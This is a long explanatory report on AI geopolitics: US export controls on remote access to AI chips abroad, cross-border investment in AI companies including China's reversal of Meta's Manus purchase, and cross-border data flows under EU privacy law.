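The evidence so far fits the optimistic reading better. The quick registrations are only modest support for it, because DeepSeek and MiniMax had to report their exports but might need permission under the final catalogue. Colville asks whether automatic licensing will be more than extra paperwork, and Akin cautions that the ministry has not released all the details of its simplified procedures. The clearest test will come when a company such as Moonshot or Alibaba tries to publish a new model with more than 2 trillion parameters under the final rules.

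## Is computing power confined to the country where the chips stand?

Moonshot or Alibaba could train such a model on chips outside China. Customs officers can stop a chip from crossing a border, but someone on another continent can still use its computing power.

Suppose Nvidia designs an AI chip in California and TSMC makes it in Taiwan. A Malaysian company buys the chip for a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, and rents it to a Chinese company that is training a model. The chip stays in Malaysia, but the Chinese company uses its computing power. American export law can apply to the chip at every stage. When people say that Malaysia has a lot of compute, they usually mean only that the chips are there.

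Something close to this example happened in Malaysia. In *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a ChinaTalk podcast from January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel put the country's new data-centre capacity at about three gigawatts over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Microsoft and Oracle built some of it, probably partly to serve ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, but Patel attributed much of the rest to ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

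### Which countries host the chips

The United States hosts most of the AI computing power that researchers have been able to locate. In May 2025, it had about three-quarters of the computing power in Epoch AI's database of large AI clusters, and China had 15%. The database covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's total, and companies have added a lot of computing power since, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages. The shares are also based on location, so a cluster in Texas counts as American even if a Chinese company rents it.

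In *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins recorded which AI chips customers could rent in each region where the largest cloud companies offer computing. They called countries with chips suited to training the Compute North, and countries whose chips were more useful for inference the Compute South. Countries where these companies offered no AI chips were Compute Deserts.

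The method shows which kinds of chips a country hosts, but not how many. It also leaves out government supercomputers and the private clusters of AI laboratories, so a country marked as a "desert" on this map could still have a capable national supercomputer. The boundary between training and inference is also less clear than it was. Kimi K3 needs at least ten H200 chips just to hold its weights, so a country with only older chips could not run the largest open models well, let alone train them.

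### From chip controls to the Diffusion Rule

American controls began in October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required licences to ship advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment to China. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production* explains that this was unusual because, since the Cold War, the United States had mostly used export controls together with its allies to keep weapons and closely related goods from spreading. It now acted alone, against one country, and restricted ordinary commercial products. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that being a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that America needed "as large of a lead as possible." The rules also covered some goods made abroad with American technology, so they could apply to a chip from a Taiwanese factory.

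A year later BIS tightened the rules. It stopped testing how fast chips exchange data and instead tested their performance density, which is processing power relative to size. To stop companies from sending chips to China through other countries, it extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. It also restricted exports anywhere in the world "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau.

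The 2023 rule did not explicitly mention renting. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers of advanced AI chips, partly because data centres there could rent computing power to Chinese companies that were not allowed to buy the chips.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners had almost unrestricted access, while China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes had none. Dozens of countries in between, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, each had a limit on how much computing power they could import. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls*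 (2025) compares the system to wartime rationing. A company from the middle tier could apply for a special status that would let it import more than six times its country's ordinary limit.

The tiers also limited where American companies could build. Under the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, a large cloud company with the most privileged status could keep no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the top tier. The rule also created an export classification for closed weights, ECCN 4E091. Without it, a company could have avoided the chip limits by training a model in the United States and sending the weights abroad.

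American industry and several allies protested against the AI Diffusion Rule, and in May 2025 BIS decided not to enforce it, two days before most companies had to comply. At the same time, BIS warned suppliers that providing chips to a data centre that trains models for Chinese companies could be a sign of a prohibited military use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The warning did not generally ban renting computing power.

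In January 2026 the US government set out conditions for selling some chips directly to China. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the amount sold for use in the United States. An outside laboratory must test each shipment, and the buyer must prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. When BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule in November, it abolished the country tiers and the classification for model weights but kept the rule covering advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

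### How the remote-access rule works

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, before public comment, and BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027. Unusually, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it.

The main addition is section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations. It applies to advanced AI chips, servers that contain them, and related software and technology. A company needs a licence to export these items, re-export them from one foreign country to another or transfer them within a foreign country if it knows that

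- they are going to a data centre outside the United States;
- the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to certain companies or for their benefit; and
- those companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in Macau or in one of the more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes, including China.

BIS decides each application individually. The table applies the rule to hypothetical data centres that have ordered H100 chips, assuming the supplier knows who the tenant is.

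| Location and chips | Tenant | Licence under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| Norway, 700 H100s | Chinese company | No, below the threshold |
| Norway, 1,000 H100s | Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes |
| Norway, 1,000 H100s | Norwegian company training a model for a Chinese one | Yes |
| Norway, 1,000 H100s | Chinese shop, only for recommending products | No, if the supplier reports it to BIS |
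| Texas, 1,000 H100s | Chinese company | No, the chips have not left the country |

The National Law Review points out that the rule covers exports and transfers abroad, so it does not stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips inside the United States, as in the Texas case. The American government can at least inspect a data centre in Texas and order it to stop, but the computing power still reaches China.

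An older control may still apply to the first case. BIS says its 2023 rule requires a licence if a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. If the Norwegian data centre had only 1,000 H100s and rented 700 of them to one Chinese company, it would be below the new threshold but over the 50% limit.

BIS's interpretation was surprising given its earlier advice on cloud computing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable." Under BIS's interpretation, some data centres in Southeast Asia may have been breaking the law for three years. BIS encourages such companies to report themselves.

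US export controls also apply after delivery. If the Norwegian data centre opens with only European customers and later rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as a new transfer, although the chips have not moved. The operator needs a licence even if it had no part in the original import. The United States cannot repossess delivered chips, but it can forbid the owner to rent them to certain customers and refuse to license replacements.

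### What 12 million TPP amounts to

TPP measures how many operations a chip can perform per second and how precise they are:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing the threshold by this figure gives the number of chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

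A data centre can therefore provide up to 757 H100s to companies covered by the rule without a licence under section 744.24. Fewer of the newer chips are needed to exceed this limit. The National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200s, 223 of its B300s, or four of the large racks in which Nvidia sells the B300 generation would exceed it. Unless BIS raises the threshold, smaller and smaller groups of chips will exceed it as chips improve. The abandoned Diffusion Rule set a higher limit, allowing 26.9 million TPP per customer per year without a licence.

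The limit is a much greater obstacle to training than to inference. Suppose each of 758 H100s sustains 400 trillion operations per second, about 40% of its peak at the 16-bit precision common in training. Together they perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. The largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take these chips more than two years:

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 67 million seconds, or about 770 days

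The same number of H200s, which have the same TPP but more memory, could hold about 75 copies of Kimi K3. A Chinese company could therefore serve many foreign customers from a data centre below the threshold, though it could not train a competitive model there in a reasonable time. This fits BIS's stated aim of preventing companies from training advanced models on American chips.

A company might try to avoid the limit by renting 700 chips in each of several places, so the rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres, meaning sites that share resources and work as one. The link can be purely digital. Training one model across several sites would probably make them linked. It is less clear that the rule would catch a company that rented from unrelated operators and ran a separate copy of its model at each, since the copies would not need to share work.

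The law firms also differ on whether to add together the computing that separate tenants receive. WilmerHale describes the threshold as applying to the total for all covered companies at a data centre, so two unrelated Chinese tenants with 500 H100s each would exceed it. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track the computing given to each customer group, which would leave both tenants below the threshold. Counting them together is safer for the operator.

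### The 90-day deadline and the five countries

Data centres that already provided this much computing to covered companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence. Those without one must then stop providing it or "face future export restrictions," according to the rule as quoted by Morrison Foerster. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition the licence would lift. The threat of losing access to future chips may be enough to make operators comply, because most will want to replace their machines within a few years.

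A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever rents them. BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will divert chips from these countries, and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries to the list. For each application, BIS will consider how good the country's own export controls are and how well the country cooperates with American enforcement.

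Companies do not need this licence if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in the United States and the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. According to the National Law Review (2026), the report must name the parties, their ultimate parents and any other end users, and give the type and number of chips. Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Johor as long as its supplier filed these reports, while a Malaysian competitor there would have to wait for a licence to buy the same chips. Microsoft would still need a licence under section 744.24 if it planned to rent enough of them to Chinese companies.

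### Who is really renting?

A chip seller rarely knows its customer's customers. It might sell servers to a data centre in Thailand, which sells capacity to a reseller in Singapore, which rents it to a start-up owned by a holding company in the British Virgin Islands. The holding company might be the only party in the chain with a link to China.

BIS has dealt with this problem by requiring sellers to obtain information about how a data centre checks its own customers. Under American export law, a seller who is aware that a forbidden use is highly probable counts as knowing about it. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, the law presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. The seller must also tell the buyer that a later change of use may need a licence.

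The checks must cover direct and indirect ownership or control, which BIS says is meant to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says the licence requirement itself applies to anyone located in the listed countries, or owned or controlled by people there. Most other law firms say it applies only to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is there. The difference would matter to a start-up in Singapore whose controlling shareholder lives in Shanghai. Jones Day may have merged the licence test with the wider questions sellers must ask, but a cautious supplier would probably turn the start-up away under either reading.

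Paperwork checks work best when companies tell the truth. A reseller can give a false name, and a Chinese company can set up an intermediary that looks independent. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes American suspicions about Megaspeed, a company that reportedly made deals worth $12 billion for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. If buyers did divert chips on that scale, existing checks missed a lot of hardware that inspectors could have counted. Counting chips would not reveal remote use, because an inspector could confirm that every chip was still in its rack and learn nothing about who was using it.

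The best records of actual use are the operator's own, such as invoices, account details and logs of who reserved which machines. They could show that a supposedly small customer was using 2,000 chips around the clock. The government is asking operators for honest records, but operators earn money from such customers, and BIS's interpretation of the 2023 rule gives those with past Chinese tenants another reason to be careful about what they reveal.

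The US Commerce Department has therefore also put pressure on governments. It will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and could respond with import restrictions or by adding companies to its list of restricted entities, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Shortly before the rule, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use. These figures would not show who is renting the chips, but they could reveal missing ones, since a data centre that claims to run thousands of chips but uses little power must have put them somewhere else.

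### Will customers go to other suppliers?

Opponents argue that such controls give buyers a reason to avoid American technology. A Thai operator that buys Nvidia chips now faces a licence application, checks on all its customers and the risk of losing a large tenant if American law changes. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns lenders that a late licence could reduce a project's income and the value of its collateral. If a Chinese company offered usable chips without these conditions, the operator might find them attractive even if they were somewhat slower. If it bought them, the United States would lose the sale and its influence over how the data centre is used.

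But the operator may have few alternatives. The rule also covers chips designed or made abroad if American technology went into them in certain ways, so buying from another country may not avoid it. BIS warned in 2025 that using advanced Chinese-designed chips, including Huawei's Ascend series, risks breaking American law. The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made abroad, which limits how many they can offer foreign customers.

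The rule probably gives most data centres little reason to switch. Katten, for example, expects that projects in Europe can keep buying American hardware for ordinary customers. Operators that depend on Chinese tenants have more reason to switch, as do local companies in the five countries, which need a licence even if all their customers are local. Chinese companies that lose rented capacity can move to American data centres, stay below the threshold or make do with domestic chips. The rule took effect too recently to show which they will choose.

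### What the host country gets

A country that hosts a foreign-owned data centre can collect taxes, sell electricity and land, and gain some construction and maintenance work. Local companies may get faster connections and can store data without sending it abroad. The host also has legal power over the building, so it can inspect the site, require reports (as Malaysia plans to), or cut off the electricity.

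Hosting a data centre does not in itself give the country's own researchers or companies any computing power. The owner decides whom to serve and at what price, and may have promised the whole building to one foreign tenant before it opened. A university in Johor could be a few kilometres from thousands of H100s and have no access to them. Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, meanwhile, use an American model without any AI chips in the country. To secure computing power for local users, the host government would have to reserve some capacity for them as a condition of its permits, or buy chips itself.

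Even a locally owned data centre with American chips is not fully under local control. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes an exchange in which data centres get controlled hardware and are expected to help maintain American security rules. The host country's parliament may allow a data centre to serve Chinese customers, but the operator could still need permission from Washington. If the operator went ahead without it, the existing chips would keep running, but the operator might not be able to buy the next generation.

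## Who may invest in another country's AI companies?

An Abu Dhabi fund could buy shares in a Californian AI laboratory, which could then spend the money on a data centre in Malaysia. Statisticians could count the same dollar under the country of the investor, the laboratory or the data centre. Their choice strongly affects whether AI capital appears to stay within national borders.

### Three maps of the same money

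The best-known figures on AI investment are grouped by the country of the company that receives the money. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), American AI companies raised $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025, or 83% of the world total of $344.7 billion. Chinese companies raised $12.4 billion and British ones $5.9 billion. The data firm Quid, which supplied the figures, counts financing such as venture capital and private equity for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. A Japanese investment in a San Francisco company would apparently count as American.

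The Chinese figure understates the country's total investment in AI because Quid leaves out government guidance funds, through which the Chinese state invests both to make a profit and to advance its policies. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That is more than the $131.8 billion of private investment Quid records for China since 2013, but less than American AI companies raised in 2025 alone.

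The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* also counts money by the investor's country. It covers only venture capital, which goes to young private companies.

| Place | Received by AI companies there, 2025 | Supplied to AI companies anywhere by investors there, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $194 billion | $124 billion |
| European Union | $15.8 billion | $14.5 billion |
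| China | $13.9 billion | $17.2 billion |
| United Kingdom | $13.8 billion | $20.7 billion |

American companies received $70 billion more than American investors supplied, which suggests that foreigners provided at least 36% of their venture capital. But the investor figures are incomplete. If $124 billion is 56% of the total, as the OECD reports, all investors together supplied about $221 billion, while companies received $258.7 billion. The missing $37 billion or so probably came from investors whose country the database does not record. Even if all of them were American, some foreign money would remain:

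$194 billion − $124 billion − $37 billion = $33 billion, or 17% of what American companies received

American investors surely put some of their $124 billion abroad, which makes the foreign share higher. A fund's address also does not show whose money the fund manages. A Californian venture firm may be investing for a Canadian pension fund or a Gulf state.

A few large deals can change these totals. The five largest made up nearly $63 billion of the OECD's figure for 2025. The totals also depend on the database used, since three British deals came to $6.7 billion, more than Quid's figure for the whole United Kingdom.

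Counting investment by where companies build gives a third result. The *World Investment Report 2026* (2026), from the UN trade and development agency UNCTAD, tracks greenfield projects, in which a company builds a new facility in another country. It values the greenfield data-centre projects announced in 2025 at more than $270 billion, over a fifth of the total for all greenfield projects. France, the United States and South Korea were the leading hosts. In Quid's data, French AI companies raised only $4.4 billion that year and South Korean ones $1.8 billion, so both countries matter much more as places to build data centres than as homes of AI companies.

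Announced values are estimates of future spending, and UNCTAD warns against treating them as money that has already crossed a border. Amazon's plan to invest over $35 billion in India, for example, runs until 2030 and includes logistics. Greenfield figures also leave out data centres that companies build in their own countries, so they cannot show what share of the world's data centres foreigners pay for.

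### Gulf money in American AI

Stargate, a joint venture to build data centres across the United States, shows how American investment totals can include foreign capital without identifying it. Its partners include OpenAI, the American software company Oracle, the Japanese investor SoftBank and MGX, a state-backed fund in Abu Dhabi. In January 2025 they announced plans to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion by 2029. American companies also build in the Gulf. In May 2025 Amazon's cloud business announced a $5 billion infrastructure deal with HUMAIN, a Saudi state-owned company.

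Gulf funds also own shares in the laboratories. MGX has invested in OpenAI, and the Qatar Investment Authority took part in Anthropic's $13 billion funding round of September 2025. Laboratories usually name their main investors without saying how much each one paid, so outsiders cannot calculate the Gulf's share. UNCTAD records $63 billion of outward direct investment from the United Arab Emirates in 2025 and $36 billion from Kuwait, but these totals cover all industries, not just AI. *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (Toledo and Montes-Rojas, 2026) cites the International Monetary Fund for the claim that most AI investment by sovereign wealth funds goes to the United States.

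American dominance and foreign investment are therefore compatible. The companies are concentrated in one country partly because investors elsewhere send their money there.

### What the two governments screen

Owning part of a laboratory does not in itself give shareholders its weights or methods. American screening of foreign investment depends largely on what the investor gets besides shares. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments led by the Treasury, can review any deal that could give a foreigner control of an American business. Since a reform in 2018 it can also review smaller stakes in businesses that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. For these stakes, the investor must gain access to non-public technical information, a seat on the board or the right to observe it, or a part in important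 decisions about the technology or data. A Gulf fund that owns 2% of a laboratory would usually escape review if it had none of these rights, but might not if it had a board seat. The president can block a deal or order the investor to sell.

The United States also limits what Americans may finance in China. Under a Treasury rule in force since January 2025, they may not invest in a Chinese company that develops an AI system trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and they must notify the Treasury of the investment if the system is trained with more than 10²³. The ban also covers systems intended for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, regardless of training compute. The largest Chinese training runs have used about twice the upper limit. Shares that trade on a stock exchange are exempt.

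A company counts as Chinese under this rule if it is incorporated or headquartered in China, if its main place of business is there, or if Chinese citizens or companies own at least half of it. In December 2025 Congress wrote the programme into law in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, which extends it to other countries, including Russia and Iran. The act gave the Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to write new regulations.

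China's security review of foreign investment, in its present form since 2021, covers direct and indirect investments that may affect national security. Foreign investors must report a deal in advance if it would give them control of a business in certain fields, including important information technology and other key technologies. Beijing may now be going further. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* relays a report that American investors need Beijing's approval to put money into Moonshot, StepFun or ByteDance. If that is right, an American fund seeking a stake in a leading Chinese laboratory must satisfy both governments, and the US government may forbid the deal outright.

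### How China reversed the Manus purchase

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. Butterfly Effect, the start-up behind it, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). It launched Manus in March 2025, building it on Western and Chinese models trained by other companies.

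In May 2025 the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus. Manus then closed its Chinese offices, laid off employees and moved to Singapore, where its parent company reincorporated. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) describes this as a way to avoid American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI. Moving to Singapore would not have been enough to avoid them under the Treasury's ownership test if Chinese citizens still held half the company. But a limit on training compute is hard to apply to a company that trained no model of its own.

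Accounts differ on how much of Manus left China. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reports that the headquarters and core team moved to Singapore. IBTimes UK, citing the New York Times, says the development teams were in Beijing and Wuhan at the time of the sale.

Meta bought Manus for more than $2 billion in late December 2025, after only a few weeks of checks. Neither company asked Chinese regulators to approve the sale or the earlier move, according to five people cited in The Standard's *Blocking of Meta's AI startup buy raises risk*. Several Chinese agencies began reviewing the deal in January. In March, officials summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing and barred them from leaving the country.

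On 27 April 2026, China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), prohibited foreign investment in the AI startup Manus and told the parties to cancel Meta's purchase of the company. Meta replied that the deal had "complied fully with applicable law" (Associated Press, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, 2026).

By then Meta owned Manus and had built Manus's technology into some of its own products. *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reported that by 12 June Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus. On 11 August Manus announced that it was independent again. It told some users that it would delete the data they had generated since 29 December, the date of the acquisition, and gave them until 23 August to save copies. *Manus splits from Meta after China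 orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) quotes Manus's explanation that it had to comply with rules "in specific parts of the world."

### Can a company leave China by moving?

Global Times defended the order by citing the company's connections to China through technology, talent and data, and the possible harm to Chinese industry. It argued that the place of incorporation was not the issue. Under this test, moving the company out of China achieves little, because its engineers did the original work there.

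Manus's founders were in China and could not leave, and Meta sells a lot of advertising to Chinese companies. These facts probably gave Beijing more power over the deal than any claim to Manus's shares. A legal theory alone would not have forced Meta, an American company, to give up Manus, a Singaporean one.

The Standard quotes Lam Zhen Guang, a lawyer at Clyde & Co, who expects investors to demand real separation from China, including the transfer of intellectual property and research work, instead of a "paper relocation." That would reassure investors but could worsen the problem with Beijing, whose complaint was that Manus had cut its ties. ChinaTalk expects the change-of-owner trigger in Announcement 48 to bring similar deals under export law, even if the company has moved abroad. Founders who want foreign buyers would therefore have to leave before they develop anything valuable, or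 ask for permission.

Han Shen Lin of the consultancy The Asia Group concluded that Chinese AI is "not for sale to American companies, full stop." One case is weak evidence for such a broad rule, and at least one Chinese AI video company has moved to the United States. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times quoted a person briefed on the order who saw it mainly as a warning and a bargaining chip before a Trump-Xi summit, because a completed deal is so hard to undo. Meta's retreat over the following months makes that interpretation less convincing.

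China could reverse Meta's ownership of Manus more easily than the transfer of knowledge. Meta had access to the company's technology and staff for several months, and its engineers would keep what they learned even if the deal were undone.

### A model of capital between rival blocs

Regulators can count the deals they block, but not the investments that nobody proposes because the politics look too risky. Toledo and Montes-Rojas use an economic model to estimate the wider cost. They simulate two large economies, one ahead in AI and one behind, whose companies use AI capital such as chips and data centres that they can buy from abroad. Political distance between the two, G, runs from 0 (fully aligned) to 1 and makes foreign assets more costly to hold:

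κ(G) = κ̄(1 + γG)

Here κ̄ is the cost between fully aligned countries, and γ sets how quickly the cost rises with distance. When distance grows, investors move money home, the exchange rate falls and imported AI equipment costs more. Companies invest less, and those that reach their borrowing limits also hire less. The economy that is behind in AI is harmed more because it depends on foreign AI capital and its companies cannot borrow as easily.

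A version with three blocs adds a connector, a country politically closer to each rival than the rivals are to each other. The connector can profit by passing capital and technology between them. Toledo and Montes-Rojas give it Mexico's political distances, 0.15 from the American bloc and 0.20 from the Chinese one. The table shows the simulated change in lifetime consumption if AI can readily replace workers.

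| Economy | Moderate distance between blocs (0.3) | Intermediate (0.5) | Extreme (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead in AI | −0.21% | −0.57% | −1.86% |
| Behind in AI | −1.35% | −2.92% | −6.48% |
| Connector | +0.51% | +0.72% | +0.08% |

A country that connects two blocs gains most when the distance between them is intermediate. When the distance is extreme, its advantage almost disappears because its own ties with both blocs become costly too.

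Nobody has observed these gains and losses. Toledo and Montes-Rojas adjusted the model to match some real data, including a 30% fall in direct investment between blocs, but the welfare figures come from simulation. Some of the published numbers are also inconsistent. With their estimates of 0.0102 for κ̄ and 0.0513 for γ, and a distance of 0.45 between the blocs, the costs are:

Between the blocs: 0.0102 × (1 + 0.0513 × 0.45) ≈ 0.01044

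Between the connector and the blocs, on average: 0.0102 × (1 + 0.0513 × 0.175) ≈ 0.01029

The connector's cost is only about 1.4% lower, yet the paper reports a difference of roughly 40%. A γ a hundred times larger would give about 43%, so a percentage may have been mistaken for a fraction. But that correction would not produce the paper's figure of 0.048 for extreme distance either. The mechanism is plausible, but the sizes of the effects are unreliable until someone reconciles these numbers.

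The model also treats political distance as an obstacle that grows gradually, whereas Meta faced an outright prohibition. Singapore had connected Chinese engineers with American money until Beijing refused to treat Manus as a foreign company. Singapore is also one of the five countries for which Washington now requires special licences for advanced chips, so both governments are limiting what can pass through it.

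## Which data crosses borders to build and use AI?

Developers train today's large models on public web pages they have copied from all over the world, usually without asking anyone. So nobody could promise to delete those pages the way Manus could promise to delete some users' recent data when it split from Meta.

Three kinds of data cross borders for AI. Public web text, which developers use for training, has moved almost freely. The prompts and files that users send to hosted models fall under privacy law if they concern identifiable people. The third kind is data that governments class as sensitive, such as genomes or details of critical infrastructure, and they restrict where it can go. These kinds overlap, for example when a doctor pastes a genetic test result into a prompt.

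### Training text from the public web

Developers collect web text with crawlers, programs that download a page and then the pages it links to. Common Crawl, an American non-profit, has crawled billions of pages and lets anyone download its archive. Developers who use the archive remove duplicates, spam and unwanted languages, then split the remaining text into tokens. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) puts the training data for Meta's Llama 3.1 at about 15 trillion tokens.

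A website owner can publish a file to ask crawlers to stay away, but a crawler can ignore it. Copyright law still applies to the copied text, and European privacy law covers any personal details in it. In October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, agreed on a proposal to clarify when organisations may lawfully use personal data for AI, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position.

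Web text moves freely, but some languages supply far more of it than others. Wilson and colleagues examined 554,300 datasets that users had shared on Hugging Face by December 2025. English made up 57% of the text datasets by volume and 42% of Common Crawl's pages, though only 18% of the world's people speak it. Chinese, Arabic and Spanish had much less text than their numbers of speakers would suggest. The datasets included 7,934 languages, but 96% of these appeared only in multilingual datasets, and usually in just a few of them.

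These figures are only a rough guide to what the leading models were trained on. About one dataset in ten had a language label, and laboratories may train on very different collections that they keep private. Language also doesn't reliably show where a text comes from, since an English page may come from Lagos or Mumbai.

Storage is even more lopsided. Hugging Face lets users choose between American and European storage, but 552,713 of the datasets were in the United States and 316 in the European Union. A researcher in Berlin who shares a collection of German text there has probably exported it to the United States, though people in Berlin can still download it.

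Companies also send some training data abroad for people to label. Wilson and colleagues surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya, of whom 51 said they had worked directly for OpenAI and 35 for Meta. The most common pay was $200 to $300 a month, while the national average was $540. The researchers reached these workers through a local collective, so they may not be typical. Workers in Kenya receive text and images and send back labels, and the finished model usually belongs to a company abroad.

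Developers increasingly use other models to generate training text. Such text made up about 40% of the 10 trillion tokens used to train Phi-4, a Microsoft model. It has no obvious country of origin, although the model that generated it was trained on web pages with identifiable origins.

### A prompt from Stuttgart

Suppose an engineering firm in Stuttgart pastes a complaint, including the customer's name and phone number, into an American company's hosted model and asks for a draft reply. This raises several questions under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

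| Question for the firm | European rule | Answer for this complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone identify the customer? | The definition of personal data | Yes, so the GDPR applies |
| May the firm use his data this way? | The firm needs a legal basis and a data-processing contract with the provider | Probably, if it needs the model's help to answer him |
| May the data go to the United States? | The European Commission can declare that a country protects data adequately | Yes, if the provider has joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework |
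| What if the provider has not joined? | Other safeguards, such as standard contractual clauses | Yes, if the firm signs the clauses and checks that American law does not defeat them |

If the firm's contract is with the provider's Irish subsidiary, the subsidiary may export the data, but it is subject to the same transfer rules. The rules would not apply to a question about the strength of a bolt, because it contains no personal data.

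The firm could replace the customer's name with a code before sending the complaint, but other details could still identify him. The Council's proposal would clarify when coded data still counts as personal.

A pending case concerns a German website that used Google Fonts in a way that sent visitors' IP addresses to Google in the United States. Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, concluded that an IP address can be personal data if the recipient has means it is reasonably likely to use to identify the visitor. His opinion does not bind the court, according to Hunton's *Advocate General Issues Opinion on Dynamic IP Addresses and GDPR Compensation Claims* (2026). If the judges agree with him, a prompt without any names might still come with personal data, because the employee's IP address can reach the provider.

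### Will the EU-US framework survive?

The Commission approved the Data Privacy Framework in 2023, after the Court of Justice had struck down two earlier arrangements in 2015 and 2020. The court had objected to American surveillance law and the lack of judicial remedies for Europeans. President Biden responded with an executive order that limits the bulk collection of foreigners' data. He also created a Data Protection Review Court inside the Justice Department to hear complaints from Europeans. *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying* (Scott, 2026) reports that the review court had received only two complaints by May 2026.

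Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, challenged the framework, arguing that the review court was not independent and that American agencies still collected too much data in bulk. The EU's General Court rejected his case in September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). His appeal to the Court of Justice is pending. The General Court judged the facts as they stood in 2023 (Verfassungsblog, 2026), so even if Latombe loses again, the judgment may not settle whether later changes in Washington have undermined the framework.

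In January 2025 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews the surveillance safeguards, lost three of its five members and therefore its quorum (Satish, 2026, *Third Time's the Charm?*). On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. The FTC enforces the privacy promises that companies make when they join the framework, and EU law requires data protection oversight to be independent.

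The privacy group noyb wants the Commission to withdraw its approval. noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) counts 259 places where the Commission's decision relies on the FTC. The group's founder, the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems, brought the cases that ended both earlier arrangements and is preparing another. The chair of the European Data Protection Board also asked the Commission for a review in a letter, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* (Talus, 2026).

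EU and US officials are less worried. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) quotes an American official who expects no practical effect because the FTC must still enforce companies' promises. A Commission official said the ruling mainly concerns the framework's commercial side, not government access to data. A contributor to IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals, likewise disputes the claim that the ruling brings down the review court. These replies only partly answer noyb, which objects that FTC members can no longer act independently, whatever powers they keep.

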